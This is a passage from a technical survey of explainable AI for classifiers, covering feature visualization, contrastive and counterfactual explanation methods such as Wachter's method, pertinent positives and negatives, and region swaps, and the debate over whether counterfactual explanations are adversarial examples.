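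In one case, a unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads when judged by a single image, which showed two eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it supported this, including one of a spoon with roughly the color and texture of fur. However, the diversity term can add unrelated details, including eyes, just to make the images differ, and it doesn't separate varieties as people would, for example soccer balls from golf balls.

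Some units responded to things with no common theme. Unit 55 in GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong things to study, a doubt Szegedy and colleagues had raised earlier. From 2022 on, researchers explored superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as a possible explanation for such mixtures.

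### Causes and correlates

Despite these difficulties, Olah and colleagues defend synthesizing images over using real photographs, arguing that it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, as in the previous section, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch caused the response. A search that starts from noise should add a branch only if it raises the activation.

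Two earlier cases support the claim. Images that Mordvintsev and colleagues made for "dumbbell" always included a muscular arm, which suggested that few or none of the network's training images showed a dumbbell without one. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a search for images that would make a captioning program write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches without birds, which suggested that the program would mention a bird even when the picture had none. The researchers confirmed this by erasing the bird from a real photograph, for which the program still produced a caption that mentioned a bird.

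The claim is weaker towards both ends of the spectrum. With almost no prior, the search finds causes that never occur in photographs, such as the checkerboards. A strong prior brings back correlations, because a generator trained on photographs tends to draw noses wherever it draws eyes. Olah and colleagues supported the claim with selected examples and didn't measure whether synthesized images help people predict what a unit will respond to. Experiments with human participants began to test that after 2020.

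## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations of image classifiers from 2017

A feature visualization shows what a unit or class responds to in general. Someone who doubts a particular label usually has a narrower question, such as why the classifier labeled this bird a crested auklet rather than a red-faced cormorant. From 2017 on, several groups drew on older work in philosophy to build methods for answering such questions.

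In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton defends the view that we explain an event by giving its cause. But an event has many causes, and most of them don't help the person asking. His later paper *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A drought explains why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries. Which cause explains the famine depends on the alternative the person asking has in mind, which Lipton calls the foil.

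On this account, answering "why P rather than Q?" requires a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains the difference only if Jones never had syphilis. If both had it, syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. *Explainable AI* (2017) repeats Lipton's point that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain "why P?", because one needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause.

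Lipton suspects that when we ask about Jones, we often want to know only what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy. Nobody can observe that, so we compare Smith with someone similar. The question is also vague, since many different histories could have left Smith healthy. With a classifier, we can alter the picture and run the program again, so we don't need a second picture for comparison. But the question is still vague, because many altered pictures would receive the label Q, and an explanation method has to choose among them.

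In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for AI researchers, who had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He drew four main conclusions. People ask why P happened instead of some Q, even if they leave Q unspoken. They expect one or two selected causes, not a complete list. Statistics don't satisfy them without an underlying cause. Explaining is also social, and speakers take account of what the listener already believes.

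Some of the evidence comes from experiments. In one that Miller describes, people watched two balls collide and judged whether the collision had caused one of them to go through a gate. An eye tracker showed that their eyes followed the path that ball would have taken without the collision.

Miller also imagines a classifier for pictures of insects and spiders. A user asks why it labeled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and is told that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings in Miller's simplified table of features, so the answer gives only one of several differences. Beetles and flies differ in the table only in their number of eyes, so the number of legs could not explain why the classifier chose "beetle" rather than "fly".

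Philosophers still disagree about whether all scientific explanations are contrastive. In *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, Shan describes one camp that thinks they all are, another that thinks none genuinely are, and a third view that the two camps disagree only about words.

### The closest input with another answer

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted to help people affected by automated decisions, such as loan applicants. They argued that an applicant doesn't need to know how the program works inside. It can be enough to learn that their income was £30,000 and that they would have received the loan with £45,000. An applicant can use this to understand the decision, contest it if the income figure is wrong, or plan for the next application.

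They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement with two parts: the program returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned score p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values are as close to the old ones as possible. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) noted that such a statement is contrastive in Miller's sense, since it identifies changes that would have led to another outcome.

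To find the new input x′, Wachter and colleagues hold the trained model f fixed and minimize

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The first term is zero when the model returns exactly y′. The number λ sets how much a miss costs compared with a change to the input. The program solves the problem repeatedly with larger and larger λ until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck, it starts from several random inputs and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations.

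For d, they recommend an L1 distance that takes account of how much each variable normally varies:

d(x, x′) = sum over all variables k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of a variable is the median distance of its values from their median. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 200 thousand pounds, the median is 30, the deviations are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 170, and the MAD is 5. A raise from 30 to 45 thousand then counts as a distance of 3. The standard deviation of these incomes is about 69, almost entirely because of the highest one, and dividing by it would make the raise count as only about 0.2. As in the example with four pixels, the L1 form tends to change few variables, which makes the explanation short enough to say aloud.

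Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for a student to get the average predicted score, which is 0. Two of their five students illustrate the results:

| Distance | White student: grade average 3.1, exam 39.0, predicted score 0.17 | Black student: grade average 3.3, exam 28.0, predicted score −0.77 |
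|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | Grade average 1.5, exam 38.4 | Grade average 5.3, exam 28.9, white |
| Squared L2, adjusted for each variable's spread | Grade average 3.0, exam 34.0 | Grade average 3.4, exam 33.4, white |
| L1 divided by MAD | Exam 34.0 | Exam 33.5, white |

Grade averages cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a huge change in grades adds little to the unadjusted distance. For another student, the search using this distance proposed a grade average of −1.6. The data code race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0, so the group ran the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the result closer to the student's original data.

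The black student's explanation shows that the prediction depends on race. The white student's explanation leaves race unchanged, but race may still have affected that prediction, because a counterfactual includes only some of the facts that a decision depends on. It may also include a fact that an applicant can't change and omit one that they can. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. The calculation also treats the variables as independent, although in practice a change in one often changes others.

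Counterfactual explanations are harder to apply to images than to loan applications. The recommended distance divides by each feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is zero for any pixel that has the same value in more than half of the images, such as a corner pixel in pictures of digits. The distance therefore needs adjustment for such pixels. Wachter and colleagues knew that searching for counterfactuals also yields adversarial perturbations, and they thought that counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them.

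### What must be present and what must be absent

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied a related idea to images with its Contrastive Explanations Method, which uses two terms from medicine and criminology. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features whose presence is enough to justify the classification, and a pertinent negative is a minimal set whose absence is necessary for it. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but a doctor will probably diagnose flu if the patient has no chills and brings up no sputum. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, and the chills and sputum are pertinent negatives.

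For an image x₀ that the classifier assigns to class t, the method finds a pertinent negative by searching for the change δ that minimizes

c · f⁻(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂².

The classifier enters through the first term, called a hinge loss:

f⁻(δ) = max{score of t − highest score of any other class, −κ}, with both scores taken at x₀ + δ.

Suppose the logit for "3" is 9 and the next highest, for "5", is 6. The loss is then 3, and the search can reduce it by lowering the logit for "3" or raising the one for "5". With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the two logits are equal. With κ = 1, it keeps falling until "5" leads by 1. Making the classifier more confident in "5" beyond that point doesn't reduce the loss further, so the other terms keep the change to the image small.

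The next two terms form the elastic net. The L1 part favors changing few pixels, and the squared L2 part discourages very large changes to any one pixel. The number β sets the balance between them.

The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to compress an image and then restore it. This one compresses digits of 28 by 28 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid. Because it was trained on real digits, it restores a digit-like image well and an image with scattered dots badly. The difference between an image and its restored copy therefore roughly measures the image's distance from the data manifold, and γ sets the weight of this term. The autoencoder acts as an image prior like those used in feature visualization, though a modest one compared with the diffusion models later used for counterfactuals.

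The method also restricts δ so that a pertinent negative can only add signal to the image. In the digit images, black means no signal, so the search can brighten pixels but not darken them.

For a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the image to keep, and the search minimizes

c · f⁺(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²,

f⁺(δ) = max{highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ}, with both scores taken at δ alone.

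The hinge loss is reversed because the class should now stay the same. The classifier receives only the kept part on an empty background. This part may contain only signal already in the image, and the elastic net makes it as small as possible.

Each step of the search follows the gradient and then makes two corrections. For example, the gradient step for a pertinent negative might propose changing three pixels by 0.35, 0.06 and −0.40. With β at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the first correction moves each change towards zero by 0.1, stopping at zero, which leaves 0.25, 0 and −0.30. The L1 term removes small changes in this way. The second correction enforces the rule against darkening by setting the negative change to zero, which leaves 0.25, 0 and 0. The program takes 1,000 such steps for each of nine values of c. It multiplies c by ten after a search that fails to reach the required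 class scores, and keeps the smallest change that succeeded.

In the paper's opening example, the classifier labels a handwritten digit "3". The pertinent positive is a set of bright pixels that still looks like a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top; adding it would change the label to "5". Together, they explain that the digit is a 3 because the first set of pixels is bright and the pixels along that line are dark. Someone turning a 3 into a 5 with pencil and eraser would probably also erase part of the upper curve, but the method isn't allowed to erase. The altered picture therefore still contains the entire 3, and a person might not label it "5" as the classifier does.

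The search produced a "5" because that class required the smallest change to the image. A user who wanted to know why the digit was a 3 rather than an 8 would need a different search. Using the nearest class suits Dhurandhar and colleagues' purpose, which is to distinguish an input from those it could most easily be confused with.

Dhurandhar and colleagues' examples also show how much the autoencoder affects the explanation. For one digit labeled "2", a small piece of the tail was enough without the autoencoder. With it, the pertinent positive included a thicker tail and more of the curve. They found the larger pieces easier to interpret, but the classifier was equally confident in both cases. Since the extra pixels weren't necessary for the classification, the smaller piece better shows what is minimally sufficient for this classifier.

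### How good were the explanations?

Dhurandhar and colleagues compared their method with LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which rate how much each part of an input contributed to the result. For digits, they compared selected pictures by eye. They asked experts to judge explanations in another experiment, but that one used 45 invoices with low, medium or high risk of fraud. The experts accepted 90.3 percent of the pertinent positives, compared with 88.2 percent of LRP's explanations and 86.6 percent of LIME's, a difference of about one or two invoices. They accepted 94.7 percent of the pertinent negatives, for which the other methods had no equivalent.

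A third test used brain scans from ten people, five of whom a classifier had labeled autistic. The explanations agreed with earlier findings about connections in the brain. But the classifier was right only about 61 percent of the time on two groups of nearly equal size, so this agreement is weak evidence that the explanations describe what the classifier had learned.

In the only quantitative test that covered all three data sets, the pertinent positives always kept the original class and the pertinent negatives always changed it. This was almost guaranteed, because the search keeps only results that meet these conditions. Szegedy and colleagues' invisible changes to photographs would also have passed the test for pertinent negatives.

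None of the experiments used color photographs, but Dhurandhar and colleagues propose treating the most common pixel value in a color image as "no signal" and any move away from it as adding signal. Brightening a black bird against a bright sky would then count as removing signal, while the same change in a close-up of the bird, where black might be the most common value, would count as adding it.

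### Attacks as explanations

The resemblance to adversarial attacks was deliberate. Dhurandhar and colleagues write that their work "demonstrates how attack methods can be adapted to create effective explanation methods". One of them, Pin-Yu Chen, had co-written a paper on elastic-net attacks. The explanation paper lists two differences from ordinary attacks: an attack may add and remove signal at the same time, and it has no equivalent of the search for a pertinent positive.

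*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) showed that finding a pertinent negative can be reduced to finding a counterfactual. If a "small and interpretable" change means one with a small L1 norm, a pertinent negative is the smallest δ for which x₀ + δ belongs to another class. If x′ = x₀ + δ, this is the search for the closest x′ in the other class, which is Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual with an L1 distance. The argument leaves out the autoencoder and the rule that δ may only add signal. With that rule, a pertinent negative is a counterfactual from a restricted set, and there may be a closer counterfactual that removes signal.

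Artelt and Hammer also criticized the number of settings in the original method. Somebody has to choose β, γ and κ, and the choice may change the explanation. For some simpler classifiers, including linear ones, they rewrote the problem so that standard solvers can find the best answer or prove that none exists.

They also noticed that a pertinent positive can be empty, because if the classifier assigns a blank input to class t, no part of the image is needed to get that class. In this case, they suggested giving only the pertinent negative or requiring some features to stay. Their search for pertinent positives often shrank the remaining features far below their original values, so they added a second step that moves these features back.

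### Swapping parts of real photographs

Goyal and colleagues expected a direct search over pixels to give uninterpretable results, so they took the changes from a real photograph of the other class instead of synthesizing them. This returned to comparing two actual cases, like Smith and Jones in Lipton's example.

Their method takes the photograph in question and a second one, called the distractor, which the classifier assigns to the class the user asked about. It runs both through the network up to the last convolutional layer. For their bird classifier, this gives each photograph a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 512 activations in each cell. The method then replaces cells of the first grid, F, with cells from the distractor's grid, F′:

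new grid = (1 − a) ∘ F + a ∘ PF′.

Here a is a list with a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for every other cell, P rearranges the distractor's cells so that any of them can go in any position, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. The aim is to change the class with as few replacements as possible. Trying every combination would take too long, so the program chooses one swap at a time. With 49 cells in each grid, there are 2,401 possible swaps. The program runs the rest of the network on the result of each one, keeps the swap that most raises the probability of the other class, and repeats until the label changes.

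The group also tried a faster version that lets a and P take fractional values and improves them by following the gradient. On bird images, it found the same swap as the full search in about 80 percent of cases.

Changing the label took an average of 2.67 swaps out of 16 cells for handwritten digits. For birds, it took 7.4 swaps when the other species was random and 5.3 when it was a similar one. Most of the published pictures show only the best single swap, which favors the other species but would often be too small to change the label. The published composites, with a piece of one photograph pasted onto the other, are only illustrations. They were never run through the classifier, since the swaps were made among its activations.

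In tests with known answers, the method always located the shape in simple images containing one shape, and the regions it chose in bird photographs lay on the bird 97 percent of the time. The most important cell in the first photograph stayed the same in 78 percent of cases when the distractor was replaced with another photograph of the same species, but in only 42 percent when the replacement showed a different species. The explanation therefore depends on the foil, as it should on Lipton's account.

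However, the swapped regions showed the same body part in both birds only 20 percent of the time. In one failure, the method replaced a bird's head with the other bird's long legs. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, required both regions to show the same part and used several distractors at once. Their explanations matched parts 27 percent more consistently than a competing method's and were about ten times faster to compute. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) observes that such improvements did not change the underlying way of editing.

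Goyal and colleagues also tested whether people learn from the explanations. In short sessions, 26 graduate students in machine learning used nine training pictures to learn to distinguish two bird species, then classified five new pictures without help. After a mistake in training, some saw the swapped regions. Others saw a heat map from GradCAM, which highlights the regions that most support the predicted class. The rest were told only that they were wrong.

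| Feedback after a mistake | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| Swapped regions | 78.77% |
| GradCAM heat map | 74.29% |
| No explanation | 71.09% |

The advantage over no explanation reached a confidence level of 87 percent, below the customary 95, and the advantage over GradCAM reached only 51 percent. In a smaller test with nine people who knew no machine learning, accuracy rose from 61.7 to 72.4 percent. These results suggest that the explanations help learners, but they don't show that the contrast helps more than an ordinary heat map.

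### Contrastive heat maps

Ordinary heat maps explain "why P?" and often look much the same for similar classes. In *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (2023), Wang, Wang and colleagues give the example of a flamingo, where GradCAM's maps for "flamingo" and "spoonbill" highlight similar regions. Comparing the two maps therefore gives little idea why the classifier chose one class over the other.

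Their method produces a pair of maps for the contrast itself. It does compute an altered picture along the way, but users never see it. Writing Z for a logit, x for the photograph and x′ for the altered version, the search minimizes

Z_P(x′)² − Z_Q(x′)² + γ · (mean squared change in all other logits),

while keeping the L2 distance between x and x′ below a limit. The last term is there because a search that only looks at P and Q can disturb the scores of unrelated classes. As written, the formula rewards a large logit for Q whether it is positive or negative, so it works as intended only when that logit starts above zero. The program solves the problem in the manner of projected gradient descent, a standard adversarial attack that takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever it passes the limit.

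The method then maps the evidence for Q in each picture. For every channel in a chosen layer, it averages the gradient of Q's score over all positions to get the channel's weight, then adds up the weighted channels to produce the map. Subtracting the original picture's map from the altered picture's map gives the two heat maps. The negative map marks regions where the evidence for Q rises, and the positive map marks those where it falls.

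For the question "why flamingo rather than spoonbill?", the negative map highlights the head and the positive map highlights the body. Wang and colleagues conclude that the birds differ mostly in the head and have similar bodies. But they define the positive map as showing what matters for P, here "flamingo", so a user could also reasonably read the body as a reason for choosing "flamingo".

Replacing the network's trained weights with random ones changed the maps greatly, so the maps depend on what the network has learned. The researchers also asked 100 students to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they felt in the model or in their understanding of it. The contrastive maps averaged 4.34, compared with 4.02 for GradCAM and 2.93 for a third method. A convincing map would also score well if the classifier's reason were bad, and the study didn't measure whether the students could predict the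 classifier's answers any better.

A heat map can draw attention to the head without showing whether the beak should be longer, flatter or another color. Without the altered picture, viewers also can't tell whether its head looks more like a spoonbill's or has changed only in ways that people can't see.

The different answers leave the user with different gaps:

| Kind of answer | What the user learns | What remains unknown |
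|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual | One set of changes that would be enough for another result | Which other changes would also be enough, and whether any of them could really happen |
| Pertinent negative | What one could add to reach the nearest class | What removing something would do, and how the image compares with a class of the user's choice |
| Pertinent positive | A part of the image that is enough for the label on its own | Which other parts would also be enough |
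| Swapped regions | Which part of a real example would favor the other class | Whether its color, shape or texture matters |
| Contrastive heat maps | Where the evidence for the two classes differs | What would have to look different there |

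## Whether a counterfactual explanation is an adversarial example: the debate from 2017 to 2022

A counterfactual explanation for a refused loan might be that £15,000 more income would have been enough. Given a photograph of a school bus, the same kind of search tends to return a photograph that looks identical but that the classifier labels "ostrich". The loan applicant learns something from the result, but most people are more puzzled after seeing the two photographs. Yet both searches minimize the same sum, the distance from the original input plus a penalty for missing the desired answer. Kieran Browne and Ben Swift, in *Semantics and explanation*, call this difference "the explanatory divide". Researchers proposed several accounts of it between 2017 and 2022. If the choice of distance measure causes the divide, for example, a better measure should turn attacks on image classifiers into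 explanations.

### Unsuitable distances and impossible worlds

The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label. Wachter and colleagues called the result "a counterfactual by a different name", but gave two reasons why such results don't work as explanations.

One difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples is the choice of distance measure. Most attacks make small changes to many pixels, while explanations are easier to understand when they change only a few variables.

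The other reason comes from the philosopher David Lewis's theory that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside the "space of real-images" and so don't come from a possible world. The equivalent for law students would be the grade average of −1.6 that one of Wachter and colleagues' own searches returned. They thought it at least as important for a counterfactual to be possible as to be close.

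Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Against the first, they cite an attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai that, in most cases, made a network give a wrong label by changing a single pixel. The change is as sparse as possible and people can see it, but it explains nothing. Wachter and colleagues had already cited this attack, and had claimed only that most attacks spread their changes widely. The attack shows that changing few variables isn't enough to make an explanation, but not whether a distance that doesn't simply compare pixels would do better.

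Against the second reason, Browne and Swift point out that researchers have printed adversarial images, photographed them with cheap cameras and still fooled classifiers. Manipulated pictures are also common, and an attacker can put an adversarial one anywhere. Browne and Swift concede that noise with such specific properties is very unlikely to arise by chance. But the objection is then only that adversarial images are improbable, and an improbable change can still explain a decision. For example, a rise in income from £30,000 to £45,000 can explain a decision about an applicant, even though few applicants' incomes suddenly rise that much.

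### Whether the inputs mean anything to people

Browne and Swift themselves argue that the two kinds of input differ in meaning. People already reason about income, age and grade average. If a counterfactual for a hiring decision changes the applicant's race, it explains the decision, even if it only gives the applicant grounds to reject the decision. The redness of one pixel, by contrast, is not a reason to call a picture a building. The features people consider relevant in a picture are spread over many pixels, and neither sparse nor dense changes to pixel values isolate them.

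Browne and Swift conclude that explanations of image classifiers need meaningful quantities from inside the network. In their invented example, a neuron usually responds to hubcaps. The classifier answered "building" because this neuron's activation was 0.32, and it would have answered "car" if the activation had been 0.87. This kind of explanation requires neurons with clear meanings, but they note that such neurons seem to be the exception. Meaningful directions may also combine many neurons, so there are practically endless directions to search.

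This account explains why a list of pixel values makes a poor explanation, but people don't read pictures one pixel at a time. Dhurandhar and colleagues changed the label of a handwritten 3 to "5" by adding a line that anyone could see, although no single pixel in it meant anything. Freiesleben (2020) makes a similar objection in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, citing the bird parts that Goyal and colleagues swapped.

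Freiesleben also considers attacks on programs whose inputs are tables of meaningful variables. Suppose an applicant gets a loan by declaring two more pets than she has. Everyone understands the variable "number of pets", but she has still tricked the bank's program. If explanations differed from attacks only in using meaningful inputs, attackers could use existing explanation methods on loan programs. Instead, some researchers built attacks that mostly change the variables experts consider irrelevant.

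### Freiesleben's definitions

Freiesleben proposes that an adversarial example has to be an error, while a counterfactual may or may not be one. The argument starts from an imaginary classifier that gives the right answer for every image that has one. Given a handwritten 3, a search for the closest image that the classifier labels differently might return a 9 that resembles the 3. That 9 is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it makes no errors, so the two concepts can't be the same.

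The definitions use a classifier f, an original input x, an altered input x′ and a distance d. Freiesleben calls x′ an alternative if f(x′) ≠ f(x), and then adds different conditions for each concept:

| | Distance from the original | True label of x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The smallest of any alternative | Anything, or none |
| Adversarial | Below a limit ε | Exists and differs from f(x′) |

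The explanation or the adversarial example is then the presentation of such an input to people, for instance as a sentence or a picture.

The difference in distance matters less, but it affects which features seem to be reasons for the answer. In the example with four pixels, raising the first pixel by slightly more than 0.25 changes the answer from B to A. Raising it and also darkening the fourth pixel has the same effect, but this second explanation wrongly presents the fourth pixel, which has a weight of zero, as part of the reason. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant's altered file changes her gender along with other details, although the program does not use gender. An attacker does not need to avoid irrelevant changes, and may prefer a larger change because it fools more networks.

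Freiesleben doubts that every attack method can supply explanations. A single step along the gradient isn't guaranteed to find the closest alternative input. Attackers who can't access a network may attack a substitute and rely on the result to transfer, but the substitute may differ from the network that needs explaining.

By these definitions, neither group contains the other. If an image is changed and the classifier correctly assigns it a new class, the result can be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example. A misclassified image slightly further from the original than the closest alternative is an adversarial example but not a counterfactual. The closest image to a photograph that the classifier assigns to a different class is often both. Freiesleben nevertheless describes adversarial examples as special cases of counterfactuals, which is accurate only if a counterfactual can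 be any close alternative, not just the closest.

The argument from the perfect classifier shows that the two concepts differ, but not how often an example fits one and not the other in practice. It is also a little optimistic to imagine a clear 9 as the result. Some drawings between a 3 and a 9 have no agreed label, but the classifier must still label them. Its answer most likely changes somewhere among them, so the closest counterfactual would probably be a disputed drawing, though the classifier's label for it still wouldn't be an error.

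Other researchers distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) says the terms are not interchangeable, partly because people designing attacks rarely consider the data manifold or whether a person could carry out the change. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) requires an adversarial example to be misclassified, as Freiesleben does, but names intent as the main difference. Freiesleben objects that purposes vary. A loan applicant may want a counterfactual to deceive the bank, and an attacker may want a realistic image because it attracts less attention. If intent decided the matter, whether an altered image was an explanation or an attack would depend on who was using it.

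### Why the closest flip of a photograph is usually an error

Even if the two concepts differ, it is unclear why the same search usually returns errors for photographs and sensible advice for loans. Freiesleben's explanation begins with the size of the space of images. A classifier does well on pictures similar to its training images, but these occupy a tiny part of the space. Elsewhere it has to extrapolate while still choosing from a limited list of classes. Training images from different classes also lie far apart. A search for a nearby image with another label therefore mostly encounters images unlike those the classifier was trained on, where its answers are unreliable.

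Unlike Wachter and colleagues, Freiesleben thinks that many adversarial images are realistic. In his view, completely meaningless images lie further from the original, and the dangerous adversarial images are realistic ones that the classifier hasn't seen.

Part of this follows without any assumption about the classifier. If every image within a certain distance of a bus photograph still shows a bus, any other label within that distance is wrong. This explains why a change of label very close to the photograph is an error, but not why one exists so close. The linear account and its rivals are attempts to explain that.

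Classifiers for tabular data, such as records of loan applicants, often extrapolate better than image classifiers, partly because designers can build in what they know about the subject. The variables depend on each other in simpler ways than pixels do, and changing one or two of them leaves many of these dependencies intact. Many explanation methods for tables also keep the counterfactual close to real data.

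### When there is no agreed true label

Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example requires a true label, often one that experts would give. When experts disagree, or the input is too unrealistic to judge, there is no true label, so the input can't be an adversarial example whatever the classifier outputs. This applies to the random static that Goodfellow and colleagues' network confidently labeled as an object. It also applies to Dhurandhar and colleagues' image of a 3 with an added line, if people can't agree on whether it has become a 5. Either image could still be a counterfactual, because that depends only on the classifier and the distance from the original input.

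Freiesleben accepts that true labels can be expensive or impossible to obtain, and suggests a causal definition instead. Under this definition, an adversarial example is an input with a small change to features that have no causal bearing on the true class but affect the prediction. Even a partial causal model of loan applications might show that a change in the prediction is unjustified. Freiesleben suspects, however, that causal models may be poorly suited to describing pixels.

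Browne and Swift raise a deeper problem about loans. Unlike the question of whether a picture shows a tennis ball, they see no independent truth for a bank's decision to match, because the decision itself determines whether the applicant gets the loan. Taken literally, this would mean that no loan application could be adversarial. But whether an applicant would repay is a separate question from whether the bank approves the loan, even if the bank never learns the answer for the people it refuses.

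In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) adopt Freiesleben's definition and apply it to an imagined bank. A program scores each loan application, and a panel of experts makes the final decision, partly because European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. The panel's decision serves as the true label. Useful advice has to change both the program's score and the panel's decision, because an applicant who improves only the score will still be refused the loan.

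In one group's experiments on common data sets, the choice of classifier and distance measure often affected how adversarial the advice was more than the choice between an attack and an explanation method did. Robust and accurate classifiers led to less adversarial advice. An algorithm's name is therefore a poor guide to whether its results are errors.

### When the algorithms coincide

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared what the algorithms return. They began with a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. If s is the target score, the shortfall is m = s − f(x). With a squared L2 distance, Wachter and colleagues' method looks for the change δ that minimizes

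(w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖².

Setting the gradient to zero gives

δ = m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²).

Here λ multiplies the distance instead of the penalty for missing the target, so lowering it has the same effect as raising λ in the original method. For the same classifier, DeepFool returns −f(x)·w / ‖w‖². Carlini and Wagner's attack gives δ = c·w, where the constant c weights success relative to keeping the change small. All three changes are multiples of w, so they point along the gradient and differ only in length. If the target is a score of zero and c = m / ‖w‖², the three coincide as λ approaches zero.

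In the example with four pixels, m is 0.5 and ‖w‖² is 5.25. With λ = 1, the change is 0.08·w, which raises the score from −0.5 to only −0.08. With λ = 0.01, the score reaches about −0.001. As λ approaches 0, the change approaches DeepFool's answer, about 0.095·w. With a target of zero, Wachter and colleagues' method and DeepFool agree only in this limit. Pawelczyk and colleagues name a nonzero value of λ at which the methods agree, but their proof drops a factor of 1/λ.

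When the settings don't match, Pawelczyk and colleagues derived upper bounds on the distance between the results. Since both changes are multiples of w, this distance is the length of w times the difference between the multipliers. The bound tightens as the original score approaches the target, so inputs near the boundary get more similar results. For neural networks, they replaced the network with its linear approximation near each input.

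They also compared two methods that search through a generator, which keeps the results close to real data. C-CHVAE produces explanations, and the natural adversarial example method produces attacks. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generator and may change every variable. Suppose the generator enlarges any change in its input code by at most a factor L, and the searches succeed at distances r₁ and r₂ from the original code. The results then lie within Lr₁ and Lr₂ of the starting point, so they are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart.

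The experiments used three tables of personal data and no images. The tables covered the incomes of 48,842 people, 10,000 defendants released on bail and 1,000 credit applications. None of the measured distances exceeded the bounds. The group also ranked the variables by how each method changed them and calculated the correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The averages for neural networks on the two larger tables were:

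| Attack | Bail: Wachter and colleagues' method | Bail: C-CHVAE | Income: Wachter and colleagues' method | Income: C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Natural adversarial example | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Each explanation method was most similar to the attacks that search in the same way. Wachter and colleagues' method was much closer to DeepFool than to the attack that corresponds to C-CHVAE. Similarity therefore depended more on whether a method used a generator than on whether its inventors meant it to explain or to attack.

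But the setup made agreement more likely. Pawelczyk and colleagues let every variable change and used the L2 distance throughout, not the L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend. This removed the difference in distance that Wachter and colleagues had given as a reason why counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ. Pawelczyk and colleagues also didn't check whether the new answers were correct. They ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. On Freiesleben's definition, that depends on whether people who make the suggested changes would in fact deserve the new decision, which similar outputs can't show.

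### A different distance for photographs

Freiesleben left it to experiments to determine whether a better distance measure would stop the search from finding errors in photographs, but gave a reason to doubt it. People see almost no difference between an adversarial image and its original, so a measure that matched human judgment would also put them a tiny distance apart, and the search would still find the adversarial image.

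In 2021, Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, tried a new distance on photographs. (Russell had also worked on the original counterfactual method with Wachter.) Their search minimizes

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ · Σ‖aₗ(x′) − aₗ(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖².

M(x′) is the score of the original class minus the highest other score, so it is negative once the label has changed. T is a negative target, −2 in most of the experiments. aₗ(x) lists the activations in layer l, and the sum runs over several layers. This middle term is called the perceptual loss, although it compares the classifier's own activations rather than measurements of human perception. Its weight λ′ was usually 10,000, compared with 1 for the pixel distance.

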